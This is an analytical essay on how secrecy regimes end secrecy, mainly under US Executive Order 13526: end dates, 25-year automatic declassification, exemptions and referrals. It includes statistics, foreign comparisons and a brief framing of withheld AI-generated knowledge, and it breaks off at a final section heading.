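# Time limits, automatic declassification and appeals in secrecy regimes, and their use for withheld AI-generated knowledge

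## What a secrecy regime is and why secrecy needs an end point

A secrecy regime is the set of rules and offices through which an institution decides what to keep secret, who may see it, and when the secrecy ends. Governments run the best-known ones, to protect military, diplomatic and intelligence information. Time limits, automatic declassification and appeals all concern when secrecy ends, which governments have tended to neglect.

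In the United States, whose secrecy regime is the most fully documented, classification is an official decision that information must stay secret because its release could damage national security. Declassification ends classification, either by official decision or under a rule. It does not in itself publish the information, so a declassified file can go unread by outsiders for years.

### How information becomes an official secret

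US presidents have set most classification rules by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governed the system in August 2025, the date of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ISOO is part of the National Archives and oversees classification across the government.

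Under the order, four conditions must hold before anyone can make a new secret. An official with the proper authority must take the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. And the official must reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The size of that damage then fixes the level:

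| Level | Damage to expect from disclosure | Officials with authority up to this level, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave | 694 |
| Secret | Serious | 963 |
| Confidential | Some damage | 4 |

Reasonable people will disagree about where "serious" stops and "exceptionally grave" starts. Under the order, an official in significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about the need to classify should not classify. But a proviso to the second rule states that it creates no rights a court can enforce.

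The figures in the table add up to 1,661 delegations of what the order calls original classification authority, reported to ISOO by 19 agencies. By comparison, almost 60,000 people held the authority in the early 1970s and fewer than 5,400 in 1995, according to the chapter *Rethinking Classification* by the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), a bipartisan body usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan.

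Many people can classify information without delegated authority, through what is called derivative classification. Anyone with a security clearance who copies, extracts or summarizes classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. They may also classify information by applying a classification guide, an agency's written list of what is classified, at what level and for how long. The Moynihan Commission estimated that three million people in government and industry could classify derivatively, and found that they accounted for 94 percent of classification actions over six years. The share has probably grown since. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, ISOO counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one.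 ISOO has published no government-wide count for any later year because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

A single line in a classification guide can settle the status of thousands of documents. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found deficiencies in eight. Its inspectors also read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and the sample was small and came from five agencies, so the 34 percent should not be read as a rate of needless secrecy. Missing sources still make later review harder, because a reviewer who cannot trace a marking to the decision behind it will find it hard to tell whether the reason for secrecy still holds.

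### Why secrecy outlasts its reason

An official who is unsure whether to release a document can be blamed if she releases it and harm follows, but nobody will find out if she withholds a harmless one. Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, trace complaints about this imbalance back to 1956, when the Coolidge Committee, a Defense Department panel, wrote that a subordinate might be severely criticized for letting sensitive information out but "is rarely criticized for over-protecting it". A House subcommittee under John Moss reached the same conclusion two years later, and the 9/11 Commission reached a similar one about sharing information half a century after that. Goitein and Shapiro add that excess secrecy does real harm, but the harm is spread over so many people that no one can trace it to a particular official.

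Each time the document comes up for review, the reviewer faces the same imbalance, because releasing it carries a personal risk and deferring the decision doesn't. More reviews alone will therefore not fix the problem, which is the main practical reason for rules that end secrecy unless someone acts to extend it.

Officials also keep secrets for less respectable reasons than caution. Holding secrets gives them standing, agencies use secrets in disputes over authority, and some have things to hide. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed colleagues to classify documents on radiation experiments with human subjects if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The current order forbids classification to conceal violations of law or to prevent embarrassment. But as Goitein and Shapiro point out, the ban depends on the classifier's intent, so a classifier who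 can think of any national security reason, however weak, can deny having a forbidden motive.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to push back as they ordinarily would. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. A business harmed by a foolish licensing rule can read the rule and complain to its representative, but nobody can complain about a memo they don't know exists. A US Navy report from the Second World War, "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", stayed classified until 1958, although it included an article from a 1916 museum quarterly about sharks near New York. It came out after the Moss subcommittee asked whether it warranted classification. The order encourages officials with authorized access to challenge classifications, but Goitein and Shapiro found that agencies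 offered them no reward for doing so.

Reviewing old secrets is also expensive. In its chapter *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, the Moynihan Commission estimated that the government held over 1.5 billion pages of classified records at least 25 years old, and reported that line-by-line review cost a dollar or more per page by some agencies' estimates. The page count is rough because agencies extrapolated it from file boxes, some of which turned out to contain shoes or other objects. Still, an agency with a current mission and a fixed budget will rarely choose to spend money reviewing records from 1955.

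No one knows how much of this secrecy is unnecessary. For years ISOO estimated that between one and ten percent of classified documents were classified needlessly. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought that only ten percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. The Moynihan Commission doubted that anyone could settle the number. The argument from incentives does not depend on it, because if no one is punished for wrongly withholding information and no one sees the errors, they will accumulate whatever their starting level.

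### The democratic case for a time limit

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) gives a reason to think excess secrecy is worse than wasteful, which is that citizens cannot approve or punish what they never learn about. Yet some policies they would approve of only work in secret, such as a rescue raid, which is useless once announced. Thompson concludes that secrecy is defensible in a democracy if the decision to keep it can later be judged. An end point makes that judgment possible, and without one, whoever keeps the secret may never have to answer for it.

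Unlike a right to request documents, a time limit works even when nobody outside suspects that the secret exists, but it can expire too late to help voters. Sagar notes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections can serve as a check only if voters have the information to judge an incumbent's performance. Elections come every few years, while US records generally lose their classified status after 25 years, by which time the officials responsible have usually left office and many have died. A limit of that length still serves historians well, but anyone who accepts Thompson's condition needs shorter limits, or quicker routes to review, for decisions that voters ought to weigh.

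The Moynihan Commission recommended time limits as a way to protect secrets. It concluded that over-classification had made the people who ran the system lose respect for it. Officials of unquestioned loyalty routinely leaked secrets to win policy disputes, and the most important secrets were treated no better than trivial ones. The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes every secret as having a life cycle, with some needing protection for a day and others for a generation, and proposes a statute based on this idea. Classification would lapse after ten years unless the agency recertified the particular information based on a current assessment of risk. After 30 years, all information would be released unless its release would demonstrably harm an individual or ongoing government activities. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote that Congress had largely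 ignored the recommendation. Most US limits on secrecy still rest on an executive order that the next president can rewrite.

### The security case against fixed limits

The people who hold secrets have a serious argument against setting end dates in advance. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that a government must control information that gives it a significant advantage over adversaries, or that would give them a damaging advantage over it. Such an advantage ends when the other side catches up, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The Moynihan Commission reports that officials told to mark documents with an end date objected that the task took a "crystal ball".

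They can add that the two errors are unequal in their effects as well as in the blame they attract. An agency can still release a secret it has kept too long, but it usually cannot get back one it released too early. The order reflects this difficulty, since it lets officials reclassify released information only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it. Some disclosures would also get a human source killed. Items that are harmless on their own may reveal something sensitive in combination, and the official who sets a declassification date does not know what other information an adversary will have by then.

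These are good reasons not to apply one limit to everything, but much weaker reasons not to set limits at all. An official who cannot foresee when a danger will end also cannot foresee that it will last, so the difficulty of prediction does not justify an indefinite term. The Commission also found that some officials who regularly created and used secrets did not share the objection. In their experience, it was predictable when much classified information would stop being sensitive. Parts of a military plan become common knowledge once the operation takes place, and diplomatic material often loses its sensitivity within months or years. The Commission attributed some of the resistance to poor training and unenforced requirements.

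What remains in dispute is which kinds of information do not expire.

### Secrets about events and secrets that are usable methods

How long a secret stays dangerous depends on why it is dangerous. Suppose a government hides the fact that it once bribed a foreign minister. Disclosure could send the minister to prison, break the alliance or harm the agents involved, but circumstances change, and after fifty years the record may interest only scholars. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous because of what a reader can do with it, which will be much the same in fifty years. The Moynihan Commission made a similar distinction, holding that a decades-old report on a foreign country's politics may pose no risk at all, whereas information that would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons will always require zealous protection.

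The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Both the bribe and the recipe qualify. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where the general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification (summarized in *Types of information hazards*). A summary of a dangerous method may therefore be dangerous even if it leaves out the details.

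The line between events and methods is less clear than the examples suggest, because some methods also become less sensitive with age. In the 1990s, US intelligence agencies began to declassify more than 886,000 reconnaissance satellite images that had once seemed certain to stay secret. A spying technique loses its value when the target learns of it or a better technique replaces it, but a technique for making a weapon keeps working even when better ones exist. Files can also contain both events and methods. A report on an old operation may name a source or describe a device, and reviewers who fear such passages resort to reading line by line.

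Withheld AI-generated knowledge is a result that an AI system produced and that a company or government keeps from the public because releasing it might cause harm. One example would be a working attack on widely used software, which is a usable method rather than a record of an event. The US classification order would not cover the attack if a company had discovered it for itself.

Secrecy of any of these kinds can end in four ways, which differ in who has to act. If it ends on a date fixed in advance, nobody has to do anything. If it ends with an event, such as the completion of an operation, someone has to notice that the event has happened. If it ends unless renewed, the holder has to justify more time or the secrecy lapses. If it ends by a decision on request, an outsider has to know enough to ask, and the information stays secret if nobody does.

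## Setting an end date or end event when information is first withheld

The argument for choosing the end point at the start is that the official who makes a secret knows why it matters, while anyone who reviews it later has to work out the reason again. Section 1.5 of Executive Order 13526 requires officials to set an end date or end event when they classify information.

### The steps in section 1.5

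The Obama administration's order ties the date or event to how long the information will stay sensitive. When the date arrives or the event happens, the information is automatically declassified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* rules, which implement the order, require the official to look first for a date or event less than ten years away that coincides with the end of the sensitivity. If she cannot find one, she ordinarily sets a date ten years after her decision. If the information needs protection for longer, she may extend the period to up to 25 years.

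If an official classifies the route of a military convoy on 1 March 2026, and the convoy will travel in June, the end event should be the convoy's arrival. If she classifies an assessment of a foreign army on the same day and cannot tell when it will stop being sensitive, she should set the end date as 1 March 2036. She can set a date as late as 1 March 2051, but only if she concludes that the sensitivity requires it.

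The ten-year default is a fair answer to officials who complained that setting dates required them to predict the future. It requires no forecast, and a later official can extend the term if ten years proves too short. Before the date passes, an official with authority over the information may extend the term to as much as 25 years from the record's origin, but only if the information still meets the standards for classification. The official must also make reasonable attempts to tell all known holders of the information. To withhold the information after the date has passed, the agency must classify it again, document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in the decision or direct it.

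These limits have two exceptions: information that would clearly and demonstrably reveal a human source, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which may stay dangerous however old they are. Both can be withheld for up to 75 years.

The order also provides that no information may remain classified indefinitely, a principle the White House presented as new in 2009. Some documents from earlier orders still carried markings such as "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which kept them classified until the originating agency decided otherwise. An official can now replace such a marking with a term of up to 25 years from the document's origin. If nobody does, and the record has permanent historical value, it stays classified until the general 25-year deadline.

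A historically valuable record can also stay classified for 25 years if the official who classifies it sets no end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes declassification after ten years as automatic in such cases, but under the order, ten years is the default that the official is supposed to write on the document. Leaving the date blank can therefore keep a record secret for longer than following the default, which gives officials an incentive to omit it.

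### Dates and events

An end event can match the reason for secrecy more closely than an end date can, but only if the event is observable, someone records the day it happens, and the office holding the file is certain to hear about it.

Suppose a government is negotiating the lease of an airbase and wants to hide the highest rent it would pay. "Until both governments sign the lease" is a good end event because the signing is public and dated, and the office with the negotiating file will notice it, since that office has to carry out the lease. "Until disclosure would no longer harm relations with the host country" is a bad end event because it happens on no particular day and nobody is responsible for announcing it. To find out whether it had occurred, someone would have to repeat the first official's judgment, so the instruction works the same way as the old indefinite marking.

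Even a well-chosen event may never happen, since the talks could collapse before the lease is signed. The order's ten- and 25-year limits apply to events as well as dates, but an official seldom knows in advance when an event will occur. The simple solution is to write both an event and a date, such as "the signing of the lease or 1 March 2036, whichever comes first". The same solution works for a software flaw kept secret until a patch is released, since the patch may never come out.

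End events are also harder to apply to copies. The negotiators know whether the lease exists, but an analyst in another department who finds a copy of their memo eight years later may not. She would have to look up the history of the airbase to tell whether the memo was still classified. If the memo had an end date, she could just check the calendar, and a computer could do the same when sorting millions of files. Events therefore suit a small file that stays with the people who made it, and anything that will circulate widely needs a date.

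### What officials write in practice

Agencies reported that 70 percent of their original classification decisions in fiscal 2011 had a term of ten years or less, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President* for that year. The share later fell, although the 2011 figure alone suggests that officials were using the shorter terms as intended. The table combines that report with the office's *2014 Report to the President* and *2015 Report to the President*.

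| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Share with ten years or less | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 224,734 | 74% | 76.6 million |
| 2011 | 127,072 | 70% | 92.1 million |
| 2012 | 73,477 | 48% | 95.2 million |
| 2013 | 58,794 | 61% | 80.1 million |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 40% | 77.5 million |
| 2015 | 53,425 | 15% | 52.8 million |

The percentages imply that decisions with terms over ten years fell from about 58,000 in 2010 to about 28,000 in 2014. Decisions with shorter terms fell faster, so their share shrank. ISOO attributed most of the drop in original decisions in 2011 to agencies' greater use of classification guides. If agencies moved routine, short-lived secrets into their guides, those secrets would no longer count as original decisions, and the share of short terms would fall without officials becoming more secretive.

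That explanation does not work for the last year. Between 2014 and 2015 the number of long terms rose from about 28,000 to about 45,000, while total decisions rose by fewer than 7,000, so officials were choosing long terms for a larger share of decisions.

The percentages also don't show whether officials thought about how long each secret should last. The National Archives' *Standard Form 311* (2016), which agencies use to report their decisions, has only two categories for duration, up to ten years and over ten up to 25 years. A secret that ends after six weeks is therefore counted the same way as one that gets the default ten years.

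The totals also combine agencies that count in very different ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Instead of Ramping Up, Declassification Activity Slowed in 2011* (2012) points out that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each reported four original decisions for 2011, though few agencies keep more secrets. The State Department reported 48,968. It and the Defense Department, excluding the armed services, accounted for 88 percent of the total. The 70 percent figure therefore mostly reflects those two departments and is almost no guide to intelligence secrets.

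Whether the dates take effect is also disputed. *The FY 2010 ISOO Report to the President* (2011), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a group that seeks the release of government records, calls the ten-year designation "completely arbitrary". It adds that documents with such dates will not be declassified after ten years, so researchers will still have to request them one by one. Legally, this is wrong, since the information loses its classified status on the date. But agencies must mark declassified records as declassified before releasing them, and until someone does so, a file in a box is still marked "Secret" on its cover. The post gives no count of overdue documents, but it comes from people who regularly request them, and their complaint is what one would expect if a rule changes a document's legal status without assigning anyone to act on it.

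### How one date spreads through copies

Derivative decisions outnumber original ones by hundreds to one, so the term an official chooses or writes into a guide matters far more for the documents others derive from it than for her own.

When a new document draws on several classified sources, its author must carry forward the date or event with the longest period among them. Suppose an analyst writes a memo in 2026 about a troop movement, a trade negotiation and the performance of a satellite. The classification of the first source ends in 2027, the second in 2031 and the third in 2046, so the whole memo is marked for 2046. Each paragraph carries its own classification level, but the order doesn't require a separate date for each. If a colleague later copies only the sentence about troops, she will probably write 2046 again unless she uses the memo's source list to find the original date.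 In fiscal 2024, ISOO's inspectors found documents with missing source lists and documents with improper durations.

The process thus replaces short dates with long ones, never the reverse. The rule is understandable, because a document has to stay secret as long as its most sensitive sentence does. Authors can limit this effect by putting that sentence in a separate classified addendum. The order requires this whenever practicable if classified information makes up only a small part of a document, but it has no similar requirement to separate short-lived secrets from long-lived ones.

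Using a classification guide can also restart the time limit. The 25-year ceiling on a document classified from a guide runs from the date of that document, so a fact that a guide has protected for 20 years can enter a new report and be withheld there for up to 25 more years. Because the ceiling applies to each document separately, the fact may stay classified for as long as the guide lists it and people keep writing about it.

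Much then depends on whether agencies keep their guides accurate and current. One of the nine guides that the Information Security Oversight Office examined in fiscal 2024 did not properly specify dates or events for declassification, which leaves everyone who uses it to guess. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years, including how long information stays classified. In one such round, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reviewed 73 guides, cancelled 12 and merged one, and reported no changes to the length of classification. Perhaps every term was right, but I would trust the review more if it had found a few too long and a few too short.

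### Laws that cap the term and its renewals

Other countries have put limits of this kind into statutes. Brazil's 2011 access-to-information law sets maximum terms of 25, 15 and five years for its three levels of secrecy, counted from the date the information was produced. Officials may instead choose an event as the end point, provided it occurs before the maximum term runs out, so the law includes the backstop that the airbase example lacked. Only the top level can be renewed, and only once, by a commission drawn from several ministries. A Brazilian state secret can therefore last 50 years even though renewals are capped.

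Mexico's general transparency law of 2015 set tighter limits. Officials could withhold information for up to five years, and for up to five more if they showed that the reasons still held. For a few subjects, such as strategic infrastructure, they could ask an outside transparency body for a further extension. In 2025 Mexico replaced that law and abolished the national body that had handled such requests at the federal level, which shows how a time limit that relies on an outside body depends on that body's survival.

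The Tshwane Principles are non-binding standards that civil society groups and experts completed in 2013. Under them, the classifier should state the date, conditions or event that will end the secrecy. The law should also set a presumptive maximum period, whose length each country decides. Secrecy should continue past that maximum only in exceptional circumstances, and only if a different decision-maker approves the extension and sets a new deadline.

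That last requirement is the clearest difference from the American rule, under which the official who set the first date can also extend it any number of times within the 25 years. Someone who has already defended a secret is badly placed to judge whether it still needs defending. An old American rule took a similar approach to the initial term. At the office that negotiated the future status of Micronesia, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of original classification* let only the president's personal representative set a term over six years, so other staff could not choose a longer one merely to be safe. The representative was to use the power "sparingly" and had to give a reason.

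### How to tell that the dates have stopped working

If officials are judging how long each secret will stay sensitive, their end dates should vary, because information about convoys, negotiations and satellites stays sensitive for different lengths of time. When nearly every document is withheld for exactly the maximum period, officials have stopped making that judgment and are applying the limit by default. Setting many documents to exactly ten years is less harmful but suggests the same habit. A form that groups durations into only two ranges cannot show either pattern, so an inspector would need the actual dates from a sample of documents, sorted by subject.

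To test end events, an inspector can take a sample of documents that have them and ask two people who did not write the documents whether each event has happened, and when. If they disagree, or neither can find out, the event was a poor choice and the document needs a date. The inspector should then pull documents whose end dates have already passed and see how the agency handles them. If staff still lock them in the safe and refuse requests for them, the agency is ignoring the dates.

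## Automatic declassification and its exemptions

Many classified documents have no end date, or have one that nobody has acted on. Under Section 3.3 of Executive Order 13526, a classified record of permanent historical value automatically loses its classified status after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed it. An agency can keep specific information classified for longer only if it has an approved ground for doing so, called an exemption.

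### Which records the rule covers

The Obama administration's order automatically declassifies a record on 31 December of the year it turns 25. Memos from January and November 1990 were therefore both due for declassification on 31 December 2015. If nobody can tell when a record originated, the 25 years start on the date an official first classified it.

The rule applies only to records that the National Archives has judged worth keeping permanently. These make up about 8 percent of all classified records, according to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013), by a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum who has followed the program for years. Temporary records stay classified until their scheduled destruction, or longer if the agency still needs them.

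Records that no archivist has appraised have no deadline for automatic declassification. If the Archives later judges them permanent, the deadline is 25 years after their creation or five years after the appraisal, whichever is later. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David 2007) found that the Navy's guided missile files from the 1940s had still not been appraised.

The rule also excludes Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information kept secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and Formerly Restricted Data, a related category on the military use of nuclear weapons. Nobody has counted these records, but David guessed that the Department of Energy held at least two or three billion pages and other agencies about another billion.

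Several provisions postpone automatic declassification for records that the rule covers. If an agency keeps a group of papers together as one file block, the 25 years run from the newest paper in it. David found a collection on foreign military bases that ran from 1944 to 1991 and so was not due for declassification until 2016, when its oldest papers were 72 years old. Agencies can also get up to five more years for film, tape and other media that are hard to review, and up to three for classified records they overlooked.

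### Nine grounds, three deadlines

To exempt information at 25 years, an agency head must show that releasing it would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to have one of nine effects. Each agency may use only the grounds approved for it. The table gives the number of these approvals among the 32 agencies and components listed in the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026).

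| Expected effect of release | Approved at 25 years | At 50 years | At 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reveal an intelligence source, or impair a method in use or available for use | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| 2. Help someone develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 3. Impair US codes or codebreaking | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| 4. Impair state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon | 19 | 9 | 0 |
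| 5. Reveal war plans still in effect | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 6. Seriously harm foreign relations | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| 7. Impair protection of the president and others | 22 | 9 | 2 |
| 8. Reveal current vulnerabilities or seriously impair emergency plans | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| 9. Violate a statute or treaty | 21 | 10 | 2 |

Several of these grounds stop applying after a certain event. The fifth no longer applies once the military drops a war plan and no active plan reuses its elements. The eighth protects only vulnerabilities that still exist. The second, on weapons of mass destruction, has no such condition.

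At 50 years, the order itself exempts human sources and key weapons design concepts, the same two exceptions that apply to end dates set at the start. The table leaves out these exemptions. To exempt anything else, an agency must show that the case is "extraordinary" and propose the exemption within the five years before the deadline. At 75 years, even the names of sources and the design concepts lose their protection unless the agency obtains a new exemption.

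An agency must submit each proposed exemption at least a year before the deadline. It has to describe the information in detail, explain why it must stay secret, and give a date or an independently verifiable event that will end the secrecy. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of officials from several departments, can reject the proposal or set an earlier date. If it does, the agency head can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified during the appeal.

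Agencies usually make these proposals in a declassification guide, which lists the specific items they want to exempt. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that an exemption has no effect until ISCAP approves it, and that without approval the records lose their classified status. An agency that misses the paperwork deadline should therefore lose the ability to keep the records secret, whereas inaction usually favors secrecy.

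Agencies must review declassification guides at least every five years, as they must classification guides. ISOO's notice gives approval dates for 31 declassification guides, and 22 of those approvals were more than five years old in August 2026. Some agencies may have reviewed an old guide and found nothing to change, or had a new one pending. But reviewers in many agencies are still applying judgments that ISCAP approved in 2018 or 2019.

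### One memo from 1990

Suppose an officer at an American embassy in Europe writes a secret memo of four paragraphs on 12 June 1990. One paragraph covers embassy staffing, and another reports what the host country's president privately thinks of a neighboring leader. A third names a CIA informant. The last quotes an intercepted message in a way that reveals which code the National Security Agency (NSA) has broken. If the exemptions approved in 2026 had applied in 2015 and remained in force, the four paragraphs would be handled as follows.

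| Deadline | Staffing | President's views (State) | Informant (CIA) | Intercept (NSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2015 | Classification ends | Can be exempt under ground 6 | Can be exempt under ground 1 | Can be exempt under ground 3 |
| 31 December 2040 | – | Can be exempt under ground 6 | Exempt as a human source | Can be exempt under ground 3 |
| 31 December 2065 | – | Classification ends | Can be exempt under ground 1 | Can be exempt under ground 3 |

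A paragraph "can be exempt" if ISCAP has approved the ground for that agency, but it is exempt only if it also matches an item in the agency's guide. The State Department's guide might well have an item for serving leaders but none for a man who left office in 1994. In that case, the second paragraph would have lost its protection in 2015.

No exemption covered the staffing paragraph, but a researcher who went to the Archives in 2016 would probably not have found it. David reports that every agency except the CIA reviewed its old records on a "pass-fail" basis, withholding a whole document if even one word still merited classification. The rules encourage agencies to black out the sensitive words and release the rest, but do not require it. The researcher could still file a request for the memo, which would oblige the government to separate the paragraphs, but only if she knew the memo existed.

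### Who can keep information for 75 years

Only seven of the 32 bodies hold a 75-year exemption. The NSA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense have five grounds each, the CIA has three and the Joint Staff has two. The Secret Service, the US Mint and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have one each. The other 25, including the State Department, the FBI and all three military departments, have none.

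An agency's exemptions depend partly on the age of its records, so the list does not rank agencies by openness. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites, holds all nine grounds at 25 and 50 years but none at 75. It was founded in 1961, so its own earliest records will not turn 75 until 2036, and it cannot propose exemptions for them until five years before that. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined ISOO's list only in 2026, after reaching its twentieth year.

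The State Department and the Army, however, have many records from the 1940s. Either they did not ask for 75-year exemptions or ISCAP did not approve any. Their own information from 1950 and earlier should therefore have lost its classified status by now, apart from nuclear information and records subject to one of the delays.

The 50-year test is less exceptional than its wording suggests, since 28 of the 32 bodies have met it for at least one ground. When an earlier version of the list came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* remarked that "the extraordinary had become quite ordinary". It also printed a reply from John Fitzpatrick, then director of ISOO, who said that ISCAP had approved no blanket exemptions, made some agencies narrow their proposals significantly, and struck out some items. The Mint's 75-year exemption, for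 instance, covered only the security specifications of the gold depository at Fort Knox, which dates from the late 1930s and is still in use.

Fitzpatrick's answer is plausible, and the Mint's case shows why a record's age can be a poor guide to its sensitivity. But outsiders cannot easily check his answer for the larger agencies. The public list gives only the numbered grounds, so it does not show whether a ground protects one blueprint or a million pages. The specific items are in the declassification guides, which agencies may classify.

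### Why the deadlines slipped

Presidents had tried deadlines before. President Nixon's 1972 order set a 30-year limit that agency heads could override in writing, and President Carter's 1978 order told agencies to review their permanent records at 20 years. President Reagan dropped most of these requirements in 1982. According to David, agencies declassified 100 million pages in the last three years of Carter's order and fewer in the 14 years of Reagan's order.

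President Clinton introduced the present rule in April 1995 with Executive Order 12958. Under the order, all permanent records from before 1975 would lose their classified status in April 2000, and later records would follow as they turned 25. Agencies had five years to deal with some 1.5 billion pages. Clinton assumed that they would take samples, concentrate on the sensitive files and release the rest in bulk, rather than read every line.

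Virtually every agency read its records line by line, including old and low-level material, and many took years to set up a program. In November 1999, five months before the deadline, President Clinton moved it to October 2001 for records that concerned a single agency and to April 2003 for records that concerned several or dealt with intelligence sources. In March 2003, President Bush moved it again, to the end of 2006, and allowed three more years for records that needed review by more than one agency and five more for film and tape. The 2009 order removed the fixed date for finishing the multi-agency reviews.

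Agencies could also exempt whole series of files from the program if the information in them "almost invariably" fell under one of the nine grounds. In 1998 the White House exempted nearly 190 million pages in this way. These included 94.5 million pages from the CIA, or 60 percent of its records covered by the rule, and 1.6 million from the State Department, or 3.8 percent. The FBI had the broadest arrangement, a little-publicized 1995 agreement with ISOO that permanently exempted all of its records on privacy grounds.

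The FBI gave up that exemption in 2006 after a preliminary review showed that it did not need one so broad. On 31 December of that year, 270 million pages of its records were automatically declassified without review. No other records are known to have been declassified this way that day. Every other agency appears to have finished reviewing its records first, or to have had an exemption or extra time for the rest. The FBI's pages still needed a privacy check before anyone outside could read them.

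The rule has therefore worked mainly by pressuring agencies to review their records, and has hardly replaced review at all. The pressure was effective, with about 1.3 billion pages declassified from 1995 to 2011 according to ISOO, far more than in the decades before. But agencies also learned from each postponement that a deadline might move if enough of them were going to miss it.

### What reached the public

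David collected figures for individual agencies over the same 17 years, some of which appear below with the shares worked out.

| Agency | Pages reviewed (millions) | Pages declassified (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 | 86 | 84% |
| Army | 295 | 188 | 64% |
| Navy | 592 | 371 | 63% |
| Air Force | 108 | 44 | 41% |
| CIA | 170 | 37 | 22% |
| Justice Department | 100 | 20 | 20% |

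The totals are probably too high. If three agencies each cleared their own part of a document, all three may have reported it as declassified, and some agencies seem to have counted pages that were never classified. The shares also don't measure importance. David found that most of the material that reached the National Archives was lower-level, and that it included very few files of defense secretaries from the late 1950s to the early 1970s.

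Pass-fail review partly explains why important documents stay classified. They tend to draw on many sources, so they are more likely to contain one word that makes the whole document fail. In one backlog at the National Archives, reviewers could not declassify any of the 4.5 million pages that contained information from specially protected intelligence programs.

Delays in transferring records to the National Archives keep some of them from the public even after declassification. A record can be declassified at 25 years but stay with the agency that created it for another 25. The CIA and the NSA had 50-year retention periods for all their records, although the CIA put many of its declassified pages into a database at the National Archives. The top secret files of Melvin Laird, President Nixon's first defense secretary, were due for declassification at the end of 2006, but the Pentagon did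 not have to consider transferring them until 2014. The order encourages earlier transfer, but the Archives cannot compel it.

Britain instead sets a deadline for transferring records to an archive. Under the Public Records Act 1958, as amended in 2010, government departments must transfer records selected for permanent preservation within 20 years of their creation. The previous limit was 30 years, and the government began a ten-year transition to the new one in 2013. A department that wants to keep a record for longer needs the responsible minister's approval. The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, chaired by a senior judge, the Master of the Rolls, advises the minister on these requests and on requests to keep records closed after transfer under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

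The British power to retain records is looser than the American exemptions. A British department can cite administrative need or "any other special reason", whereas an American agency has to fit its information into one of nine grounds. The council only advises, and a member of the government whose records are at stake makes the decision. But a British department breaks the rule if it simply leaves its files in storage after 20 years, which an American agency can usually do after 25.

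### Referrals between agencies

The hypothetical 1990 memo contains information from three agencies, and the State Department can declassify only its own. It has to send the memo to the CIA and the NSA so that each can review its part, a step known as referral. The memo is fully declassified only when all three have cleared it.

To limit the delay, the order requires reviewers to identify, before the automatic deadline, any records that need referral. The National Declassification Center, which the order set up at the National Archives for this purpose, then sends them out on a schedule. If an agency does not answer the Center within one year, its information in the record is automatically declassified. If the referral comes from another approved central facility, the limit is three years.

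Both periods start with the referral, so neither limits how long a record can wait to be referred. By January 2007, the office then handling referrals at College Park, Maryland, the main Archives site for classified records, had finished 11 million pages and was working on nine million more. The backlog there contained at least 75 million pages. The Center took over in 2010, with a presidential instruction to finish processing the backlog by the end of 2013. It measured the backlog at 361 million pages. By the end of 2012, almost 94 million pages had been through every step, and 57 million of those were open to the public.

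Reviewers have the same reasons to refer too many records to other agencies as to withhold too many, and the extra referrals make the queue longer. In its 2026 notice, ISOO tries to correct this by telling reviewers to refer information only to an agency with an approved exemption for it. A record older than 70 years, for example, should go only to one of the seven bodies with a 75-year ground. To apply this rule properly, a reviewer needs to see the other agency's guide. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, found in 2012 that agencies were reluctant to share their guides.

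### Mistakes and the second reviews they caused

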